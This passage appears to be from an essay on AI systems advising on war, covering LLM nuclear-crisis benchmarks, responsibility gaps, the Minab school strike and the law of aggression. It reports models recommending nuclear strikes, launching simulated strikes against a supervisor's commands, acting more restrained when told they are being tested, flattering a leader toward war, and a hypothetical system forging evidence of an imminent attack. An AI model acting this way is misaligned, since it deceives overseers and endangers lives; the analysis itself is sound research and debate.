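The largest recent test of advice is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The researchers gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked what a named nuclear-armed state should do, with five options ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, though every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. The average share recommending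 either was 31% when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is hard to reconcile with a settled aim of starting wars, and it means that a leader who asked twice might receive opposite advice. The study has no human answers for comparison, but it cites an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

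Longer simulations produced more violence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

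Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents raised its choices to the maximum. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

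Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty score that Drinkall assigned to the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These results mostly concern how a state fights, so they are weaker evidence about whether a model would advise a state at peace to attack.

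Adding one sentence to a prompt can greatly change a model's willingness to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, this was true of only eight, and civilian deaths had the largest effect on the answers of the other 12. A model may therefore look more restrained in a safety test it is told about than it would be when advising a leader.

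Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one scenario, the country was certain to win without using nuclear weapons. When the prompt was in English, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus received the same prompt, so part of the tendency to launch comes from the model. Whoever selects a defence ministry's model may therefore influence the advice before any crisis begins.

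These experiments show more about how models choose means than about how they choose goals. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leadership expected it to win, and launching guaranteed victory. Jensen and colleagues listed nuclear threats among the options, so a model that picked one had not introduced the idea. Under Payne's rules, a model won by gaining ground against a rival and had to give both a public signal and a private action, which encouraged bluffing. In each case a researcher had supplied the aim, much as the operators did in the deceiving system case.

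There is less evidence about what happens after a refusal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Those models could launch weapons themselves. An adviser whose advice is refused can only argue again, distort the facts or look for someone else to persuade. Simulations in which a model acts alone also leave out the person who has to be convinced, so they can't show how often the model's tendency towards force would lead that person to order an attack.

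### A system that tells the leader what the leader wants to hear

The hardest case lies between the tool and the initiator. Suppose a company trains an AI system on user approval, and users prefer answers that agree with them. A president already tempted to attack asks the system about a foreign ship. The system detects the temptation from the wording of the question and gives reasons to attack, all of them true. The president likes the answer, asks a more aggressive question and receives a more aggressive reply.

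Ward and colleagues' closest example is a video recommender that scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. It can offer what the user likes or something addictive, and both earn the same score. The recommender intends the user to watch, because if watching were guaranteed, any other choice of video would do just as well. The system in the president's office likewise intends to get approval, because if approval were guaranteed, it would have no reason to encourage the attack. But if the attack were guaranteed, the system would still gain by agreeing with the president, so by this definition the attack is a side effect.

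Under Ashton's account of oblique intent, the system could have intended the attack, even without aiming for it, if it predicted that its encouragement was virtually certain to lead to one. The attack would then be like the deaths of the passengers on the bombed aircraft. A system that predicted only the president's next reaction would not meet this condition.

Most of the tests for an initiator suggest that it was the president. The wish to attack came from the president, and a system that seeks approval would drop the subject as soon as the president did. It would have argued for restraint if the president had wanted peace. The proposal test is less clear, because the president may only have hinted at an attack before the system described one.

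The system may still have made the difference. Suppose the president's inclination to attack stands at 40 on a scale of 100, and the president will give the order at 70. If each conversation adds 5 points, the order comes after the sixth. The attack would not have happened without the system, so the system is a but-for cause. The president's original wish to attack is also a but-for cause, since without it the system would have had nothing to amplify. The system added 30 of the 70 points, all in the direction the president already favored.

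It seems right to call the president the initiator here, and the system a cause that was more than a passive instrument. This judgment is less secure the weaker the president's original wish was. If the president had shown only a moment's irritation, at 5 on the same scale, the system would have supplied almost all of the resolve behind the order. In the most extreme example, the system spent a year selecting frightening stories about a rival for a president's briefings and so produced the wish itself, although its designers wanted only to hold attention.

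Investigators can test which way a system leans by giving it the same facts twice, once in the words of a leader who wants to attack and once in the words of a leader who wants to avoid it. If the advice changes to match the leader's wish, the system is amplifying that wish. If it favours force both times, the lean comes from the system or from someone who shaped it. No particular score marks the point at which amplifying a wish becomes creating one. The reported exchange in which Grok told Donald Trump that many Venezuelans would celebrate their president's fall isn't enough to show which way Grok leans, because a flattering system and an honest forecaster could both have given that answer.

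## Whether anyone is left to answer for the decision

An AI system can initiate a strike even if it makes no sense to blame the system. The commander may have believed a false report that any careful officer would have believed, and the company may have had no idea what its software would output about a particular ship. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for an alleged situation like this, in which people are harmed but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

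### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning while in use. He argued that their makers and operators can no longer predict or control what these machines do, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly answer for a war crime the machine committed. Sparrow also thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

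When a system only gives advice, a human still chooses to fire, which seems to remove the problem. But the argument can be adapted:

1. The person who gave the order had good reason to believe the system's output, and so is not to blame for the deaths.
2. The system cannot deserve blame.
3. The people who built the system could not have foreseen that it would produce this output in this situation, and so are not to blame either.
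4. There is nobody else to consider.

If all four premises are true, nobody is to blame.

In the argued advice case, nothing misled the leader, so the leader answers for the decision just as if a general had persuaded them. The fourth premise is false in the planted advice case because a foreign intelligence service wanted the strike and arranged it. The officers involved are to blame even if investigators never identify them. The argument is more plausible in the mistaken report and deceiving system cases.

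*Dodging Blame* (Kreuder, 2026) is mostly about not knowing who is to blame, which is a different problem from there being nobody to blame. Writing about the American strike on an Iranian school, Kreuder suggests that AI can create a responsibility gap even when humans approve each target, and that such a gap can be large or small. Several minor errors may combine, and the paper trail may lead to offices far from the strike. He fears that if nobody can work out whom to punish, international law will deter fewer people.

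Better records would help investigators understand how the decision was made. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler notes that software can log which information it used and which options it rejected, whereas people making decisions under stress have always been hard to understand afterwards. He adds that such a log is only evidence, and a person still has to answer for what it shows. The kind of responsibility gap Matthias described would remain even if investigators knew everything that had happened.

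### Whether the commander had good reason to believe the report

Suppose a commander knows that one in ten of a chatbot's cargo identifications is false. Firing on such a report without a second source would be reckless, so the first premise would be false. Now suppose only one in 100,000 is false and officers made every reasonable check. The commander may then be blameless, but so is a commander who relies on an excellent human informant who makes an honest mistake. People usually call that a tragic accident, and it is not obvious why replacing the informant with a machine should create a special problem about responsibility.

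Defenders of the gap can point to the case of the deceiving system. If a human officer had forged the message, that officer would be guilty of something close to murder. When a machine produces the same forgery for the same purpose, it looks like a crime, but there may be no one who is guilty of it. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap" between people's desire to punish a wrongdoer and the lack of anyone who deserves the punishment. This explains why the case is more disturbing than an accident, though wanting to punish someone is not evidence that anyone is guilty.

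The commander may not know whether the error rate is one in ten or one in 100,000. Someone can be blameless at the moment of firing and still be at fault for an earlier choice, just as a driver who falls asleep is to blame for driving while exhausted. In the mistaken report case, the commander may not have known that a chatbot was involved. But somebody had let analysts put a chatbot's output into that format without labeling it, and may have known that chatbots invent facts.

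Filler goes further, arguing that any gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He thinks trusting an algorithm without questioning it is no better than firing on an unverified report. Kreuder sees practical limits to such questioning, because even people who know a system's faults are prone to automation bias and may have little time. These limits reduce the blame a hurried commander deserves but may increase the blame on whoever set the pace.

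Erskine denies that current machines are moral agents. She describes the danger as misplaced responsibility, in which people treat the machine as if it could answer for the decision and so feel less responsible themselves. According to Filler, she calls this abdication rather than delegation. A leader who delegates a task still has to answer for it, while one who abdicates acts as though the decision belonged to someone else.

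This is a good description of a leader who could have questioned the output and chose not to. It is less convincing about a commander who checked everything they could and was still deceived. Insisting that this commander remains responsible means making someone answer for the deaths without being at fault. That needs a separate justification, because it does not correct a mistake about where the blame lies.

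### What the builders could foresee

The third premise is ambiguous. No engineer could have predicted that a chatbot would misidentify the cargo of one Chinese ship, but an engineer could predict that it would sometimes state falsehoods confidently and that a government customer might use it for intelligence work. Similarly, people who sell faulty brakes can be to blame for a crash even if they could not have predicted where it would happen.

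Matthias's argument is stronger when a system changes a great deal after release, or when customers use it in ways its makers opposed. Kreuder mentions the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but still used systems that relied on Claude to select targets in Iran. A company whose customer ignores its objections has less control over the result, although it may still have to answer for defects it knew about and did not disclose.

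In the case where the system deceives, the builders' responsibility depends heavily on what they knew. Developers know that training can produce goals nobody chose. If they tested for such goals and found no sign of them, they may have done all that anyone could reasonably ask. If they skipped the tests to release the system sooner, the forgery resulted from a risk they had decided to ignore.

Even when all these people are partly at fault, the blame may seem too small for the harm. Suppose thirty sailors died after an analyst skipped a ten-minute check, a manager forgot to require a warning label, and a commander did not ask where a report came from. Each was careless in a minor way, but none of them did anything that seems as serious as thirty deaths. Large organisations had this problem long before AI, but a system that adds more suppliers, technicians and reviewers to a decision can make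 it worse.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Armed forces already make people answer for events they did not directly cause. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship has a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because its regulations make her responsible for the ship even when she is not on the bridge.

In 2024, the political scientist Mitja Sienknecht proposed a related approach to AI and the resort to force called proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or of a machine, that cannot bear responsibility itself. For example, a defence ministry could name an official who must approve every AI-assisted report before anyone uses it to justify force, and who agrees to answer publicly if a report proves false. The official would then have a strong reason to ask about error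 rates before anything went wrong.

But a person cannot accept guilt in advance. The official can promise to explain what happened, apologise or resign, but signing a form does not make the official a murderer. In 2021, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished several responsibility gaps, including gaps in culpability (blame for wrongdoing) and public accountability (officials' duty to explain themselves to citizens). Proxy responsibility could close the public accountability gap, but in the deceiving system case it would leave the culpability gap open if nobody had been careless.

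The official also needs the power to refuse and enough time to use it. If 240 reports arrive in an eight-hour day, the official has two minutes for each. A minister could then cite the official's signature as proof of human control, even though the official had very little control.

### The people who install the system

The fourth premise, that there is nobody else to consider, leaves out the people who connect a system to an institution's existing work. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls them integrators, and distinguishes them from the developers who build a system and the users who rely on it. They may be project managers, lawyers, security experts or interface designers. The paper's 2025 preprint observes that people commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", and so overlook this group.

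Müller and colleagues use historical examples to show how a sound technology can fail because of how people use it. In 1942, the Japanese navy reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers discover its plan to attack Midway. In 2025, senior US officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal. The app's encryption worked, but the officials accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted the danger if the officials had involved them.

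One proposal is that integrators of a commercial language model that advises on war first ask whether anyone should use it for this purpose at all. They would also check its training data for tampering, record its inputs and outputs, and tell users about its weaknesses. They might require several independent people to verify the facts before an attack based on its advice.

A search for a bad programmer or a careless commander would miss possible breaches of these duties. In the mistaken report case, the company might have described its chatbot's limits honestly and the analyst might have followed every written rule, but whoever introduced the chatbot without requiring a label on its output could still be at fault. In the planted advice case, an integrator who never looked for tampering might share some blame with the foreign intelligence service.

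Müller and colleagues describe what integrators should do before a disaster but do not work out how to divide the blame after one. Their account gives reasons to be cautious about blaming integrators. A minister can overrule an integrator or dismiss an outside consultant, and users who find the approved system inconvenient may secretly turn to a public one. It is also nearly impossible to prove that advice to start a war was wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the war. It would be fairer to judge integrators on whether they required labels, records and checks than on whether the advice was good.

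### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a problem that looks like the opposite of a responsibility gap. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

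One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with little practice flying by hand.

The same event can produce both problems. A company and a minister may each persuade the public that they could not have known about an error, leaving a junior analyst to take all the blame. Filler warns that senior leaders can benefit from claiming to have lacked knowledge or control, because this pushes accountability down the chain of command. The principle that humans are always responsible therefore gives little protection against unfair blame unless it also identifies which humans could have prevented the harm.

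Published accounts of the Chinese ship incident describe the analyst's conduct in more detail than anyone else's. The analyst may well have been careless, but the public knows too little about the people who supplied the chatbot, set the rules for using it or ordered the interception to say that the analyst was most to blame.

Blaming operators could be useful if it made them more careful, which depends on what they can check. An analyst with access to the ship's manifest can respond to the threat of punishment by reading it, but a reviewer who sees only the finished report might respond by rejecting every alarming report, including the true ones.

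### How people divide blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested how the public divides blame between humans and machines. Carro and Lagnado, who grade an AI's agency by who sets the goal and who chooses the means, asked British and American participants about a fictional bank robbery by computer. Participants rated the human and the AI from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well each could foresee the result. They also estimated how likely the theft would have been without the human and how likely without the AI.

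In the versions closest to advice, the AI instructs a man called Henry Brown, who hacks the bank. In one, the AI tells him to make money by hacking accounts at the bank. In another, it tells him only to make money quickly, and hacking is his own idea. The table compares these with two versions in which Brown gives the instruction and the AI does the hacking.

| Version of the story | Human's causality score | AI's causality score |
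|---|---|---|
| Human sets goal and means, AI hacks | 82 | 62 |
| Human sets goal, AI chooses means and hacks | 51 | 80 |
| AI sets goal and means, human hacks | 84 | 56 |
| AI sets goal, human chooses means and hacks | 93 | 27 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different ones for the versions in which Brown does the hacking: about 83 for the human and 57 for the AI when the AI set both goal and means, and 92 and 25 when the AI set only the goal. The tables are probably more reliable, because they match the reported sample of 160, while the statistical tests in the text imply 168 participants. The text also gives the AI the same score, 25.27, for causality and blame in the goal-only version, which looks like a copying error. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

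When the AI told Brown to hack the bank, participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without Brown. They still rated Brown as much more of a cause, so they were not simply applying the but-for test. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer than machines to depart from an instruction. This resembles the traditional legal view that a free act has a special place in a chain of causes. Participants also blamed the AI, scoring it 57 against Brown's 87.

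Of the four test cases, the argued advice case is closest to the experiment, and people who judged it similarly would mainly blame the leader. The comparison is loose, because the AI gave Brown an order rather than an argument, and nobody died. Brown also knew he was robbing a bank, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a commander who fired because of a forged message.

Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer in a separate experiment, in which the AI again did the hacking. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer had failed to run proper security tests. The user's causality score was 38, compared with 51 in the earlier experiment without a developer, even though the new story added that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's causality score did not change significantly. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, adding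 a developer did not significantly reduce his scores for causality or blame.

In another experiment, the AI had two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his causality score was 25, about half his score when the AI was a single system, although he had done nothing different. (In the text, the AI's score falls from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's score alone, and the average for the two components was about 73.5.) A military system may combine software from several companies, so listing its parts accurately could make the officer who used it seem less responsible.

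Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible. But the gap concerns whether blame would be fair, and people's willingness to blame someone does not show that they have chosen the right person. The results also do not clearly illustrate Elish's problem. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the distant developer far more than the user, but the story had told them exactly what the developer neglected, which the public may not know after a real military failure.

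*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money to test whether people would also pay to punish someone who followed bad advice. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 Americans then learned what each decision-maker had done and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

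They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish decision-makers who had received no advice. This fell to 4.33 after selfish advice from the AI and 4.35 after selfish advice from a person. Following selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and it made no difference whether the adviser was human. Selfish decision-makers who had ignored advice to be generous were punished more, at 6.03 points if the advice came from the AI and 6.21 if it came from a person.

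If people treated leaders in the same way, a leader who went to war on a system's recommendation would face somewhat less public anger, and one who attacked after it recommended restraint would face more. A leader who had already decided on war would then have a reason to ask for advice and to choose an adviser likely to agree. However, the experiment put a few pounds at stake rather than lives, and participants could not punish the adviser. They also learned only which choice the advice had favoured, so the experiment did not test whether persuasive or misleading advice would excuse the decision-maker more.

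### The dispute over the school in Minab

The argument over the school strike in Iran shows how quickly blame can move between a machine and the people around it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American attack on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Albergotti (2026) recalled in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI became the "prime suspect" in the following days. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a human had checked. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence and recommends targets, partly with the help of Claude.

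Less than a week later, former military officials told Albergotti that humans were to blame. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, and that an internet search might have prevented the disaster.

Some of the blame moved back to AI in October, when Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the investigation had been almost complete for months, but officials planned to delay the report until after the elections. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*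 (2026) cited Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also quoted the retired general David Petraeus, who believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts can be reconciled. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American database still listed it as a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. If Maven recommended the site because of the outdated record, and reviewers trusted the recommendation, the human error and the machine's output could both have been necessary for the strike. Petraeus's belief about who made the final decision does not rule this out.

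Saying that humans are to blame also leaves open which humans. The analyst who noticed the changes seems to have done the job properly. The people who reviewed the target shortly before the strike are the most likely to become a moral crumple zone. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Whoever left the two databases unconnected made the kind of mistake that Müller and colleagues expect integrators to prevent. Kreuder points to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, under whom the Pentagon had gutted the offices that worked to prevent and investigate civilian casualties.

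Each of these people may have had some chance to prevent the deaths, so Minab is weak evidence for a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It is a better example of the problem that worries Kreuder, because without the investigators' report the public cannot tell who knew the record was out of date, who could have corrected it, or how much anyone relied on Maven.

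## Criminal responsibility of leaders, advisers and persuaders

Prosecutors who brought a case over the Minab school would probably charge war crimes, which concern how a state fights. Starting a war is a different crime, called aggression. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals rather than states, has had power to prosecute it since July 2018. The definition of aggression excludes most people who handle an AI system's output before a strike, and it may also excuse a leader who sincerely believed a false warning.

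### The crime of aggression

*The crime of aggression* (2010), adopted by states at the Review Conference of the Rome Statute, added a definition of the crime to the International Criminal Court's founding treaty as Article 8 bis. A state must have committed an act of aggression that, by its "character, gravity and scale", is a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The article takes its list of acts of aggression from Resolution 3314. The defendant must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act while in a position to control or direct the state's political or military action.

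The word "manifest" excludes minor incidents and legally doubtful ones. States recorded their understanding that none of the three components can be enough by itself. In JURIST's *Can the ICC Prosecute Aggression When Sovereignty Shields the Aggressors* (2025), the international lawyer Carrie McDougall says the crime was never intended to cover all unlawful conduct that could threaten peace. The Canadian lawyers' magazine *The Advocate* says a passing act of unlawful force would not seem to qualify. Boarding one Chinese merchant ship would therefore probably not have qualified, and sinking it might not have either. But judges deciding whether aggression occurred must also consider the consequences, so a war that followed could count against whoever ordered the boarding.

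Aggression is also a crime that only leaders can commit. Nerlich (2017), in *The Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability*, explains that an ordinary member of an aggressor's army is not criminally responsible for the war. In the mistaken report case, this excludes the analyst and almost certainly the commander. If the commander had known the report was false and fired anyway, a court might convict him of murder or a war crime, but he would still not be guilty of aggression. To see how the law treats leaders, suppose the false report reaches a head of government, who has the air force bomb a foreign port, killing hundreds.

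The ICC could try very few such leaders. Unless the UN Security Council refers a case, both the attacking state and its victim must belong to the court and have ratified the 2010 amendments, as Gavira Díaz and Petrossian (2025) explain in *The Nuremberg Academy contextualises the ICC ASP special session*. Only 49 states had ratified them by July 2025, and a member can opt out. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, and each can veto a referral. Even if the ship incident had led to a full-scale war, the ICC could not realistically have tried anyone for starting it. The definition still matters because it is the most authoritative statement of when an individual is guilty of starting a war, and other courts can use it.

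### What a leader has to know

Article 32 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Mistake of fact or mistake of law*, excuses a defendant for a mistake of fact (a false belief about the circumstances) only if the mistake removes the state of mind that the crime requires. For aggression, the Elements of Crimes, which help judges apply the definitions, require that the leader was aware of the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the UN Charter and of the facts that made the violation manifest. The leader need not have known that the attack was illegal.

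The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Informal inter-sessional meeting on the Crime of Aggression* (2009), a record of the drafting, gives examples of relevant facts, including whether the Security Council had passed a resolution and whether another state had attacked or was about to. An attached explanatory note adds that a defendant who proves a mistake about such facts must be acquitted.

Whether a false report removes the knowledge required for the crime depends on what the report says. Suppose the system falsely tells the head of government that ships in the foreign port are carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The leader still knows that nobody has attacked, that no attack is imminent and that the Security Council has not authorised force. On the usual understanding of self-defence, bombing the port would be illegal even if the report were true, so believing it does not remove the required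 knowledge. The leader's lawyers would have to argue that striking a hostile state's weapons programme early is a legal grey area, and therefore not a manifest violation.

Now suppose the system wrongly reports that missiles in the port will launch within the hour. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack. A leader who believes the warning and bombs the port does not know the fact that makes the bombing illegal, which is that no attack was coming. The ICC would probably have to acquit the leader, even though the system's error led to hundreds of deaths.

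The same reasoning applies when the system deceives the leader. If the system forges an intercepted order to launch the missiles, the leader is as unaware of the truth as if the system had misread a genuine one, and a more convincing forgery gives the leader a stronger defence. A system whose goal was a strike would have reason to forge evidence of an imminent attack, because nothing else would make a strike so easy to justify.

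A leader in the argued advice case has no such defence, because everything the system said was true. If the system also convinced the leader that the law permitted the attack, the leader's mistake would be one of law. The drafters deliberately avoided requiring knowledge of the law, partly because leaders might then use "disreputable advice" that their attacks were legal as a defence. Mistaken trust in a system's legal advice about the UN Charter therefore usually does not prevent conviction, although mistaken trust in its factual claims about missiles can.

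### Reckless trust in a system

A leader might believe the missile warning without asking where it came from, or might bomb the port despite being told that the system raises many false alarms. Most people would blame such a leader heavily, but the prosecution has to prove what the leader actually knew. Showing that a careful leader would have known better is not enough. The delegates who discussed the Elements in 2009 considered it appropriate that the Elements contained no negligence standard.

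Recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not normally enough either. A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the warning is false is risking other people's lives, but does not know that no attack is coming. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) notes that the ICC has generally required defendants to have been highly certain of the criminal outcome. If judges required similar certainty that no attack was coming, they might acquit even a leader who thought the warning was probably false.

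Prosecutors could ask the judges to infer from the circumstances that the leader knew the truth. The judges might do so if the leader's generals said that the missiles had no fuel and the leader told them to stop checking. Careless trust in the AI system is weaker evidence of knowledge, because people often believe computers without good reason.

Their other response would depend on a disputed point about self-defence. If a state may strike first only when an attack is really coming, the leader's sincere belief is a mistake about the decisive fact. But if the test is whether the state had reasonable grounds for its belief, the quality of the evidence is also a relevant fact. A leader who knew that the only evidence was one unchecked output from an unreliable chatbot would then know the facts that made the attack illegal. Under this argument, judges could convict some reckless leaders without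 any change to the Elements, but they would have to settle a difficult question about states in order to convict an individual.

Some lawyers would instead change the standard to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. According to Coco, Christine Carpenter has suggested it for AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous". Whether an attack qualifies depends on factors including how large the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove it and how unusual the activity is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which concerns crimes by AI agents more generally, proposes strict liability for users where the risks are common knowledge.

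Strict liability would give leaders a strong reason to keep unreliable systems away from decisions about war. But it would also convict a leader who made every possible check but was still deceived by an excellent forgery. It would class that leader as an aggressor, alongside someone who invades a neighbour for its territory. A separate crime of recklessly resorting to force, with a lower sentence, would more accurately describe what a careless leader did.

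### Why the court cannot reach the software

Article 25 of the Rome Statute sets out the ways someone can be responsible for a crime. As Public.Law's *Individual criminal responsibility* shows, the article gives the court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings, so neither a machine nor a company can stand trial there. The table lists the main routes to liability.

| Route | What a prosecutor has to prove | Where it fails when software is the persuader |
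|---|---|---|
| Committing the crime jointly | The defendant shared a plan with at least one other person and made an essential contribution | Software is not a person who can join a plan |
| Committing it through another person | The defendant used someone else to carry out the crime, whether or not that person was guilty | The deceiving system uses the leader in this way, but the user has to be human |
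| Ordering, soliciting or inducing it | The defendant prompted someone else to commit a crime, and that person committed or attempted it | This describes the system in the argued advice case, but no court can try it. In the deceiving system case, the leader may have committed no crime |
| Assisting | The defendant helped in order to make the crime easier | A system that drafts the attack plan may help, but it cannot be a defendant |
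| Contributing to a group's crime | The defendant intentionally contributed to a crime by people with a common purpose | A leader and a chatbot are not a group of people |

In the argued advice case, these failures do not let anyone who deserves punishment escape it. The leader gave the order, knew the facts and can be convicted of committing the crime directly. In the deceiving system case, the leader has a defence and the system cannot be tried, so a conviction would require another human defendant.

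Coco discusses an example similar to the planted advice case. A cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it attacks hospitals and refugee shelters. Coco would treat the specialist as having committed a war crime directly, using the weapon as a tool. Other lawyers would say that the specialist acted through the machine as if it were an innocent person. Coco objects to this comparison because the machine actually is an instrument.

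That objection does not arise when a foreign intelligence service plants a false warning to deceive a head of government. The leader is a person, and the service has committed the crime through that person, whose innocence makes no difference. However, states added a clause to Article 25, for aggression alone, that limits every route to liability, including inducing and assisting, to people who can control or direct a state's action. This excludes the spy who planted the warning. The head of the spy's government does control a state, but the Elements require control of the state that committed the aggression.

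A prosecutor could argue that an outsider who can make a foreign leader bomb a port in effect directs that state's military action. This argument is reasonable if the outsider secretly controls an AI system that the leader always obeys, but much less convincing if the outsider planted one false warning and could only hope that the leader would believe it.

The clause also protects the people who built the system. Coco thinks a software engineer who deliberately designs an algorithm to incite violence could be guilty of instigating the crimes that follow. But designing one to persuade a president to start a war would normally fall outside the ICC's definition of aggression.

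### Propagandists and advisers at Nuremberg

After the Second World War, courts had to decide how far guilt for a war extended beyond the person who ordered it. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried leading Nazis for "crimes against peace", the older name for aggression. Nerlich counts twelve of the twenty-two accused as convicted of these crimes or of conspiring to commit them.

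The Nuremberg judges acquitted Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, of conspiring to wage aggressive war. They found no evidence that he had belonged to Hitler's inner circle of advisers or been closely connected with the policies that led to war. But they convicted him of crimes against humanity for inciting the murder of Jews, and he was hanged. They also acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a radio propagandist who had never been important enough to attend the meetings at which Hitler planned his attacks.

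The Nuremberg judges convicted Alfred Rosenberg, who ran the Nazi party's foreign affairs office, and Erich Raeder, the commander of the navy, of crimes against peace. Both had brought plans for war to Hitler, and the judges named them as originators of the plan to attack Norway, though each had done more than give advice. The judges acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, who had helped finance German rearmament, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of the plans for aggressive war.

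An AI system that persuades a president in private is more like Rosenberg than Streicher, because it reaches the person who makes the decision and may be the first to suggest the attack. A system that floods social media with calls for war is closer to Streicher. Under the Nuremberg judges' reasoning, even a human who did that would probably not be guilty of starting the war unless they were connected to the officials who planned it.

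American judges stated a more explicit test in 1948, when they tried senior German officers in the *High Command* case. Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression* quotes their ruling that a high-ranking officer was guilty only if he knew of a plan for aggressive war, was in a position to "shape or influence" the policy, and furthered it. Someone who tried to hinder the policy lacked criminal intent. The judges acquitted the officers of crimes against peace because they had carried out the policy but could not shape it.

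Prosecutors also charged private businessmen. Calderon-Meza's *Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression* quotes the charges against managers of the arms manufacturer Krupp, which accused them of being principals in crimes against peace or accessories to them. The court acquitted them of those charges but did not hold that a businessman could never be guilty.

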